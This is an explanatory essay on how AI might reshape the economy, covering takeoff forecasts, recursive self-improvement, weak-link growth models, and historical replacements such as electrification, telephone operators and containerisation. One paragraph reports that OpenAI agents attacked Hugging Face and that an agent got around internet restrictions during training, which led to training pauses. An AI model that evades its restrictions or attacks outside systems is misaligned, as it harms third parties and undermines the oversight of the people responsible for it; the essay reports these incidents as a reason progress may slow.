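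### The argument from retirees' property

Hanson has a different reason for hope. Societies rarely kill their retired people and take their property, so machines might leave a retired humanity in peace. He made this argument about ems, forecasting that people would control most of the Earth outside the em cities and live comfortably on their investments in the em economy. Ems could easily buy the rest of the planet but wouldn't bother as long as their cities had energy, raw materials and cooling. He thinks the main danger would be wars or revolutions among the ems. Retired ems running slowly would face the same danger, so they would have reason to help people keep the em world stable.

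Retired people are also a problem for the claim that institutions look after people mainly because they need them. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work or serve in an army again. They do so partly because pensioners vote, which supports the view that voting could keep protecting people after they stop working. But the workers who pay for pensions also have reason to support them, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

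An em copied from a human might care about people and would expect to retire, and both are reasons to respect people's property. Ordinary AI might have neither reason, and it now looks likely to take over most work before ems exist. If it does, Hanson's argument would need other support. Developers might succeed in giving machines the aim of respecting human property. Alternatively, machines and their owners might depend on the same property law as everyone else, in which case taking people's assets would make every other owner's assets less secure, including those of the companies that ran the machines.

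## Why some expect an abrupt change and others a slow one

People can use their votes and property to keep a place in a machine economy only if they have time to act. Some forecasters expect machines to outproduce people within a few years of matching them, while others expect the change to take decades. Both groups agree that AI is improving quickly, but they disagree about whether AI will come to drive its own development and whether the tasks that machines can't yet do will hold back the rest of the economy.

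### AI that speeds up AI research

Some expect an abrupt change because, if AI can do the work of the people who improve it, each improvement helps to produce the next. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three such feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips or builds more chip factories. Software has the shortest delay, because an AI company can run a better program on chips it already owns, whereas a new factory takes years to build. AI could therefore improve a great deal before much else in the economy changed.

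*AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month story of such a loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project to produce it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, a leading company has AI that programs better than its best engineers by early 2027. Hundreds of thousands of copies then take over the company's research. By about the end of the year, AI is far better than people at every kind of mental work, though most other firms have barely begun to adjust.

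Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland now expect this to happen later than in the story, but they moved their forecasts earlier during 2026. They forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, estimated that actual progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. It also lists predictions that have not come true. The public pays less attention to AI than predicted, and China has not merged its AI companies into a single national project.

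Their simplest forecast uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates it at 2 today and expects an automated coder at about 20. He assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.2, near the low end of the evidence he considers, the same calculation would give spring 2029. A large error in today's figure moves the date by only a year, but the forecast depends heavily on the doubling continuing.

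The process would continue after an automated coder is built. The August update lowers the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff, because a company has to retrain its models before it benefits from a better method. All these forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no one intervenes to slow it.

Even fully automated research might not produce explosive progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that each discovery can make the next one harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

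### Factories that build more factories

Better software alone can't do physical work such as pouring concrete or laying cables. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how physical production might catch up with software. At first, AI would direct human workers and make them more productive. Robots would then take over the manual work, including building more robots and factories. Growth would no longer be limited by the supply of human workers, as in Hanson's forecast for ems. Much later, far smaller machines might replicate even faster.

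Economists' input-output tables give a rough idea of how fast a machine economy could grow. These tables record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other goods each industry buys from the others. By treating labour as free, a researcher can use them to calculate how long a set of industries would need to produce a second copy of itself. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* estimates about one doubling a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

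Robot production might grow at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at earlier surges in demand, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, in which production growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A comparable surge would double the output of four-legged robots every five to eight months and of more mature types every 10 to 16 months. How fast production can grow also depends a good deal on where the robots are built, since a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries.

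The jumps in growth that began farming and industry were both quick, though two cases are thin evidence. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* notes that each took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, so a third jump that followed the pattern would take less than about 15 years, the economy's current doubling time.

A machine economy that doubled every year could outgrow the human one even if everyone in the human economy kept the same job. Suppose it starts with a few automated factories and power plants that produce a thousandth of what the human economy does, and the human economy grows by 2 percent a year. After five years, the machine economy is only 3 percent as large as the human one. After ten years it is 84 percent as large, and after fifteen years about 24 times as large. Machines would then account for roughly 96 percent of all output.

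*AI 2027* includes a version of this, in which governments set aside special economic zones where AI designs and runs robot factories. The zones expand until they need almost nothing from the people outside. Human cities and firms could keep their basic nature and boundaries for years, but they would shrink relative to the zones, so they would not fully persist. Most of the change would happen outside existing jobs, and tracking only whether machines fill those jobs would miss it.

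The zones would still need land, energy and raw materials, and at first they would have to buy most of their equipment from ordinary firms. A government could refuse permission. Forethought replies that competition makes such restraint unstable.

### The drop-in remote worker

AI could also spread suddenly through existing firms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a chatbot is awkward to use in a business because someone has to connect it to the firm's files, redesign the work and check the results. He expected developers to build a drop-in remote worker instead, perhaps by 2027. It would read the firm's documents, use the same software as its colleagues and work alone on long projects. Many firms might still be working out how to use weaker systems when it arrived, so the economic value of AI could jump even if the technology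 had improved smoothly.

Programming is the closest case so far. Coding agents work on the same files and with the same tools as human programmers. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Code reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. But customers started paying for agents before they were complete workers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Revenue has therefore risen steeply, but without the gap and jump that Aschenbrenner expected.

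His prediction could still come true in other occupations. The clearest evidence would be an AI that firms outside software could set up like a new employee, with the same accounts, instructions and first-week training, and without changing anyone else's work. If thousands of firms adopted it within a year or two, he would be right about the mechanism. If firms instead kept spending heavily to fit AI into their work, the slow view would look more plausible.

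How suddenly machines replace people also depends on whether building the machines requires scarce specialists. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which some workers do tasks that AI can take over, while scarce specialists are needed to produce AI and are also useful elsewhere. As firms use more AI, AI producers need more specialists and must pay them more, which limits how quickly AI undercuts the workers it can replace. If AI production needs no specialists, AI replaces all the substitutable workers outside AI production at a single level of productivity.

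The need for specialists has to be large to make much difference. Suppose specialists and substitutable work each account for a third of costs in the rest of the economy. If specialists make up half the cost of producing AI, their formulas imply that AI must become 73 percent more productive between displacing the first worker and the last. If specialists make up a tenth of the cost, the figure is only 2 percent. AI that automated its own research could therefore make replacement more abrupt in other industries too. (A monopoly in AI would slow the process, because the monopolist would charge more and sell less.)

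### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates several things that people often call "AI progress". Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into useful products, individuals start using the products, and organisations change how they work. Faster invention does little to speed up the last step, which depends on training, contracts, regulation and the habits of many people. For the same reason, businesses took decades to benefit fully from electricity.

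Those who expect a slow change expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations that make predictions about individual people, for example in criminal justice, mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because officials can understand and check them. Safety also takes time to establish. A developer of self-driving cars can't learn everything it needs from a simulator, so it has to expand from a few streets to a few cities and study the errors along the way. A more intelligent designer might make fewer errors, but it would still have to find out how real drivers behave.

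Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that as machines take over more tasks, more people will specify what AI should do, supervise it and correct it. On this view, institutions have time to adapt, and human jobs may change instead of disappearing.

The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts, banks and other existing organisations whose mistakes can harm people. It is weaker for AI companies, which are their own first customers and can change their methods within weeks. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The argument also barely applies to a new automated zone with no old arrangements to convert. Most of the economy could therefore adopt AI slowly while a small part of it grows very fast.

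### How the last human tasks could hold back growth

A weak link is a task that limits total output because the other tasks can't make up for it. Suppose a firm sells reports and has two equally important tasks, writing them and checking them. Let x and y be how much of each task it gets done, and let its output be their harmonic mean:

output = 2/(1/x + 1/y)

At first, x and y are both 1, so output is 1. If AI makes writing ten times as productive, output rises to 2/(1/10 + 1), or about 1.8. If AI makes writing infinitely productive, 1/x falls to zero, but output only doubles to 2, because writing is half of the work and someone still has to check each report.

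This doubling holds only if the writers don't become checkers. If half the staff used to write and all the writers can learn to check equally well, y also doubles and output reaches 4. Retraining therefore makes a large difference, but checking still limits output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole US economy. Let s be the share of total costs that goes to the tasks AI makes infinitely productive. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With everything else unchanged, output is multiplied by

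(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

A σ of 0.5 gives the harmonic mean. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the tasks harder to substitute for one another. The formula gives these results:

| Share of costs made infinitely productive | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent, about the share of software in US output | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| One third, about half of all pay for labour | 1.19 | 1.5 |
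| One half | 1.35 | 2 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 |
| 99 percent | 7.2 | 100 |

Most of the gain from automation comes at the end. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that weak links could bring the risks sooner while delaying the benefits. A chain fails if one link breaks, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could still do great damage by hacking the financial system.

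Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation speeding up the discovery of new ideas and new ideas speeding up automation. If automation continues as it has in US private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real, but growth would be extremely fast before that point.)

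The slower result depends on an uncertain estimate. By their approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than about 1.75 percent a year, and they estimate that it shrinks by 1.7 percent a year in private business. They based that estimate on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. If the true rate is slightly higher, growth could eventually explode, although that would still take a very long time.

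Critics mainly object to the assumed pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because machines will take over tasks earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces much of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The arithmetic of weak links is hard to dispute, but it is unclear how long the weak links will last.

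### Does the research loop sustain itself yet?

To test this question, Cunningham and colleagues start from estimates that the efficiency of AI software triples each year, so developers need a third as much computing power as the year before to train a model of the same ability. Research effort, which combines staff and computing, also roughly triples each year. At that rate, AI companies have to triple their research effort each time efficiency triples, just to keep progress steady.

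Each tripling of efficiency also adds about seven points to the ECI. The loop sustains itself if seven more points make AI useful enough to triple research effort without extra people or chips. With g as the gain in research effort per point, the condition is

1 × 6.5 × g > 1, or g > 0.15

The 1 is the return to research effort, and the 6.5 is the number of ECI points added for each unit increase in the natural log of efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3). Each ECI point would therefore have to make research about 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

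The best available estimate is that each point a model gains makes engineers 9 percent more productive. This comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said the company's AI made them four times as productive, after its models had gained 16 points. At that rate, a seven-point gain would multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3, and the company would need more staff and chips to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is increasing.

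This is too uncertain to rule out a self-sustaining loop. Another cited estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort is still tripling, that would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the survey figure already exceeds. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computing for coding agents suggests that research effort is more than tripling, which would raise the threshold again.

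AI research has weak links too. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If AI proposes ideas faster than the company can test them, the supply of chips will limit progress. AI might also improve only the parts of its software that are easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues expect such narrow progress to accelerate before broader ability does, bringing breakthroughs in mathematics while progress in messier work remains slow.

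METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides the best-known measure of AI progress. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at one hour. It also found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. By May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that its test tasks can't reliably measure longer time horizons.

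The measure is therefore least informative about the most capable models. It is also unclear what time horizon would amount to an automated coder. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one, at 80 percent reliability, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. With the horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. This uncertainty is one reason he and his colleagues now prefer coding uplift.

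Anthropic measures AI's part in research more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work Claude led does not measure how much faster research became. If those tasks made up 26 percent of research costs, and overall speed were the cost-weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of all tasks, doing them instantly would speed up research by about 35 percent, before anyone moved researchers to the remaining tasks.

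Companies can also interrupt the research loop. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. In September an agent got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. One company's pauses are a small delay on a scale of decades, but incidents that come with greater ability could keep slowing the loop, because it depends on letting capable agents use tools, which is what OpenAI stopped.

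Political resistance could do the same. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI companies could do much to settle the question by publishing figures they already have: how fast their software becomes more efficient, how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A randomised trial could give similar research teams an older or a newer model and compare their progress. The most direct evidence would be a company whose models improved faster and faster after its staff and computing stopped growing. Rapid improvement at a company that also buys three times as many chips each year is consistent with both views.

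### Will the last human tasks hold back the rest?

Jones and Tonetti mention tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as comforting a confused patient at night, running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. These tasks could limit how much better off people become. But an automated zone needs mining, power, transport, construction and repair to build more factories, so only weak links in those industries would stop it from growing.

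The two sides could therefore both be partly right. Human living standards might rise slowly because care and teaching still took human time, while machine production doubled every year. Francois (2019) explains in his comment on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that people can keep a large share of income while machines take more tasks, because customers spend a growing share of their money on the things machines can't do. That works only while people control most of the spending. If automated firms mainly bought from each other, demand for human services could grow much more slowly than the economy.

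Francois also suggests a task that people might keep even if machines did everything else better. Machines that received their goals in 2035 might pursue them in ways that people no longer wanted in 2050, so people would have to keep checking what the machines were doing and deciding what their goals should be. This would slow the economy only if machines had to wait for those decisions. Reviewing the goals every few years would give people plenty of political work but would hardly slow the economy.

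It will take a long time to tell from overall growth figures which view is right. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on private business, the paths with full and incomplete automation look the same for the next 75 years, although the first ends in explosive growth and the second in growth of about half a percent a year. The share of tasks left to people is a better guide. If it shrank by 4 percent a year across the economy, as in their computer-industry case, that would strongly support the abrupt view. If it kept shrinking by 1.7 percent a year, or if machines stopped advancing on manual work and care, that would strongly support the slow view.

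The decisive observation for factories would be a plant that made the machines for a second plant, which robots then built and ran with almost no human labour. The time between the two openings would be a first direct measurement of how fast a machine economy could grow. If electricians and repair workers still had to spend months on the second plant, the number of people who could do that work would limit how many plants could follow.

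## What earlier replacements did to firms, professions and cities

Machines have taken over large roles several times, and economic historians have measured how the surrounding institutions changed. Electric motors replaced steam engines in American factories, automatic switches replaced telephone operators, and cranes replaced dock workers. Some cities lost their buildings or their original reason for existing, but recovered or grew.

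### Electric motors in the steam engine's place

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single water wheel or steam engine drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to machines standing in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the whole network turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room and sometimes in the entire factory.

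When factories first adopted electric motors in the 1880s, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Steam engines had replaced water wheels in much the same way a generation earlier, without any large change in factory layout.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors in about 40 workshops. A department could stop its shaft when it had no work, and factories typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. Fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so this lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

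The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of wherever a belt could reach. Overhead cranes could travel anywhere in the building, and roofs could be lighter and have skylights. Workers no longer had to tighten belts or oil the shafts. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Those manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so their results may have been better than average, but the gains were far larger than any saving on coal.

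Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) gives the capacity of the motors and engines that drove factory machinery, along with productivity indexes. The table shows the shares and growth calculated from these figures.

| Year | Share of power from electric motors | Share from steam engines | Change in output per hour of work over the previous ten years | Change in output per unit of capital over the previous ten years |
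|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | +72% | +52% |

Motors provided over half of the power by 1919, but productivity had hardly begun to respond. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) find that manufacturing output per combined unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. The surge began 36 years after a motor first drove machinery in an American factory.

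### Why the gains took so long

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, turned to the history of electricity because economists were puzzled that rapid innovation in computing had brought such slow growth in measured productivity. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he attributes the slow switch to electric power largely to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building full of drive shafts had little to gain from scrapping it. A new layout paid off mainly when the owner needed a new plant anyway, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in one.

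Other businesses also had to change first. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for individual motors. Cheap power from utilities arrived later still. In 1909, manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but in 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Engineers still defended shared shafts for some kinds of work in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old shafts until 1962.

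Expensive labour, as well as electricity, contributed to the productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it by law. By the early 1920s, an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently, and David and Wright think that higher wages and electrification reinforced each other. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, and capital became more productive where electrification went furthest. Both findings are evidence that electricity mattered, but a correlation across industries can't show how much of the surge electricity alone would have produced.

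### What electrification did to firms

Existing firms could reorganise without disappearing. The Scovill company in Waterbury, Connecticut, switched to individual motors mainly because its shafts made the plant hard to enlarge, according to a case study that Devine cites. A firm could leave an old building as it was and use the new layout in the next one. It kept its customers, trade and name while almost completely rearranging its machines.

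Electrification changed what manufacturers bought from other firms. A manufacturer that had made its own power with a boiler and an engine now bought it from a utility. Small manufacturers benefited most, since many had rented space in large buildings where the landlord's shaft supplied the power. They could now set up wherever the utility's wires reached. Utilities sold less to firms that already had generators, because few of those firms wanted to write off working equipment.

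Some large companies instead took on more of the work themselves. In the early 1920s, Ford expanded into mining, lumber, glass and shipping, and within five years it had cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4. Devine draws on the historian Alfred Chandler, who found that between the First World War and 1950 a small number of large companies run by salaried managers came to dominate major parts of the economy. Chandler attributes their rise to the advantages of coordinating many business units under one management, so electricity was only part of the cause. Still, the typical firm in an industry could become much larger while the industry kept selling the same goods.

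Electrification reorganised the insides of factories but left many of the surrounding institutions in place. Its main limit as a guide to a machine economy is that electric motors only powered the machines. People still had to run each lathe and loom, so owners designed the new layouts around workers too.

### How the operator's job held the telephone system together

Factory owners could test a motor in one corner of the plant, but AT&T found it much harder to replace a single role, the telephone operator. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic telephone switch in 1889. By one account, he suspected the local operator, who was married to a competitor, of redirecting his calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but AT&T didn't convert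 its last manual exchange, on an island off California, until 1978.

Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote out billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who could not get through. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and prices on the assumption that an operator would handle every call. Feigenbaum and Gross list dozens of changes that the company had to make before a machine could take over. It needed new handsets, wiring and sometimes buildings. It also had to find other ways to monitor and bill for calls, and it needed regulators' approval for price changes.

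One of the most important changes was the letters that engineers printed next to the digits on the telephone dial. In cities with several exchanges, callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number. The letters let them dial the beginning of the exchange's name instead. The company then had to teach its customers to dial, through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations. Some customers resented doing work that an operator had always done for them.

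Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show why a company might refuse a machine that does one task more cheaply. Each activity, such as billing, requires a task of its own and a shared task, which is switching. The cost of an activity is

1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks that machines do) − β × (1 if both tasks are done the same way, otherwise 0)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of having the two fit together, whether both are manual or both are automatic. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, an entirely manual activity costs 0.85. Automating only switching raises the cost to 0.90, because the company saves 0.10 on switching but loses the 0.15 benefit of fit. Automating both tasks lowers the cost to 0.65.

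In general, automating the shared task alone is profitable only if α/2 is greater than β. Otherwise, the company has to either buy equipment for every activity or change nothing, and it may reasonably wait until the equipment improves or its market grows. The model exaggerates for clarity by assuming that switching affects every other activity equally. But it explains how a role that looks narrow from outside can be one of the hardest to hand over, even when a machine can fill it well.

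### Why small towns waited for decades

Once AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, it could repeat the process elsewhere, but it converted small towns later. The number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers, so operators' work was much more complicated in large cities. An exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections. If a switch saves the same amount on each possible connection, it saves only about one five-hundredth as much in a town with 2,000 subscribers.

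Larger cities tended to convert earlier, which fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Young women's employment rates did not predict when a city converted, so AT&T doesn't seem to have picked cities where young women were hard to hire.

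A company's needs and existing equipment mattered as well as its size. Small independent telephone companies were among the first to use Strowger's automatic switches, especially in rural areas where they could not afford to staff a switchboard all night. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it offered no real savings or better service. The independents were solving a different problem and had less of an established system to rebuild.

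It is unclear whether competition would have made AT&T automate faster. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so no rival could take its customers by automating first. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, under quite different rules, so American regulation is an unlikely explanation for the delay. The comparison is much weaker evidence against a lack of competition as the cause, because state postal services ran the telephones in both countries. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed automation, because each company would have had fewer calls over which to spread the cost of a switch.

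AT&T outlasted the occupation of telephone operator, but with a different mix of jobs. After a city converted, its telephone companies employed nearly 50 percent fewer operators and about 30 percent fewer people in total. They still needed operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and those who stayed were older on average. The companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, but fewer electricians. The number of managers rose slightly, so each supervised fewer people.

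Government offices have gone through similar changes. When the US Internal Revenue Service began to process tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it introduced a new system for identifying taxpayers and moved work from local branches to central offices. According to a 1964 government report, the change had required a review of the entire agency's organisation. The agency kept its legal powers and purpose, but many of its jobs moved elsewhere.

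### What happened to operators and to younger women

Most of the harm fell on the operators themselves, who were more likely to end up in lower-paid work or none. Feigenbaum and Gross followed these women through successive censuses, using family trees from a genealogy website to link their records because many had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that converted with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of the same age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Some displaced operators found other jobs in the telephone industry, but older women were especially likely to have left the workforce.

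Women too young to have started as operators did better. Telephone work had provided about 2 percent of jobs for women aged 16 to 25, and because turnover was high, it may have been an early job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of some age groups. Feigenbaum and Gross compared successive groups of young women before and after each city converted. Their sample covered 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had converted by 1940. Employment did not fall among the later groups. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. The limited wage data show no sign that pay fell as they moved into other work.

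Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. This seems to have worked less well in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened the economy, so recovery depended on other employers' demand for workers.

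This is the most hopeful result in the telephone case, but also the riskiest to extend to a machine-dominated economy. The switch could connect calls but could not type letters or wait tables, so young women who would have become operators had other jobs open to them. Draft horses had no such alternative. If the same machines could also type and wait tables, employers would have no obvious reason to find new uses for the people they no longer needed.

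### When the links between parts change

AT&T had decades to redesign its business because its customers had no alternative. In industries with strong rivals, the firm that leads before a reorganisation often fails to lead after it. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) studies this in the industry that makes photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The paper distinguishes a change in a product's components from a change in its architecture, the way the components work together. A company that puts a better motor in a ceiling fan changes a component, while one that starts making portable fans from similar blades and motors changes the architecture.

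Established firms coped well with better components, even when these required expensive research, but did badly when the components stayed much the same and the links between them changed. The industry went through several generations of aligner, and a different firm took the lead in each.

Kasper Instruments, an early leader, sold aligners that pressed the pattern directly against the wafer. The next generation kept a tiny gap between the two. The accuracy of that gap depended on interactions among many other parts of the machine, so the change was larger than it looked. Canon redesigned its machine to account for these interactions. When Kasper's engineers examined Canon's aligner, they concluded it was a copy of their own and missed the important differences.

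Henderson and Clark explain this by arguing that a firm comes to resemble its product, with a team for each component. The teams learn which questions they need to ask each other and which they can ignore. When the links between components change, these habits lead people to look in the wrong places, and no one is responsible for noticing. Feigenbaum and Gross draw on the same research to explain AT&T's case, where installing a new switch without other changes would have left the rest of the company poorly matched to it.

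The study covers a few firms in one industry, and it concerns products rather than whole workplaces. If its findings also apply to workplaces, existing firms should manage well while machines fill roles one at a time, since each replacement resembles a new component. They would be most at risk when machines make a different set of roles worthwhile. Even then, other firms would replace those that failed, and the industry could survive.

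### Cities that recovered from destruction

Cities have survived shocks that would have put almost any firm out of business. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities and left some others nearly untouched. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to estimate how much the bombing had changed each city's population by 1947, then tested whether the hardest-hit cities grew faster afterwards.

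The typical city returned to its former size relative to other cities within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima was back on its pre-war trend by around 1975. The estimated effect of wartime losses on later growth was close to −1, which is full recovery: a city regained about one percentage point for each one it had lost. If the damage had been permanent, the effect would have been about 0.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) applied a similar test in *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II* and found that cities in West Germany tended to recover, but the effects of the bombing lasted in East Germany. They think the likely reason is the two countries' different economic systems. People and firms that could choose their location went back to the old places, but this tendency was weaker where planners decided what to rebuild.

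Bombing destroyed a city's buildings and removed many of its residents, but left advantages such as its harbour, railways and place among neighbouring towns. Machines that took over office work might in some ways do the opposite, leaving the buildings standing but removing one of the main reasons to be in them.

### Towns that outlived their purpose

*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) examines towns that offer a closer comparison because their original advantage disappeared. Boats heading inland on the rivers of the south-eastern United States had to stop at the fall line, where they met the first rapids. People carried the cargo around the falls, and traders settled there. Some of the falls also drove mills. Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, grew up at such places. In the nineteenth century, railways and other new transport made it unnecessary to carry cargo around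 the falls, and factories later stopped relying on water power.

Bleakley and Lin found that in 2000, areas near the places where rivers cross the fall line were still roughly three times as densely populated as other places along the same rivers. This difference should have faded if a city lasts only as long as its original advantage. Old buildings and roads could explain part of the gap for a while, but they wear out, and the gap lasted for more than a century. Bleakley and Lin think the better explanation is that people and firms gain from being near each other. This gives newcomers a reason to choose a large town even after its original advantage is gone.

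### What containers did to ports

A new technology can change where work is best done, as shipping containers did for ports. Before the 1950s, gangs of dock workers loaded ships by hand, one crate or sack at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross note that cranes took over this work only after companies had invested heavily in new ships, standard containers and new ports. Container ports need deep water and a lot of flat land for stacking containers. The old docks in the middle of large cities had too little of either, so much of New York's cargo moved across the harbour to New Jersey, San Francisco lost its trade to Oakland, and London's central docks closed.

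In *The Local Impact of Containerization*, Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2021) estimated how container shipping affected American counties. They used each port's depth before containers existed to predict which ports would adopt them, because the ports that did so might have been growing anyway. Container ships sit lower in the water, so deep ports were cheaper to convert. They found that containers caused nearby counties to grow about twice as fast between 1950 and 2010 as other coastal counties with ports. Most of the gains went to places where land had been cheap.

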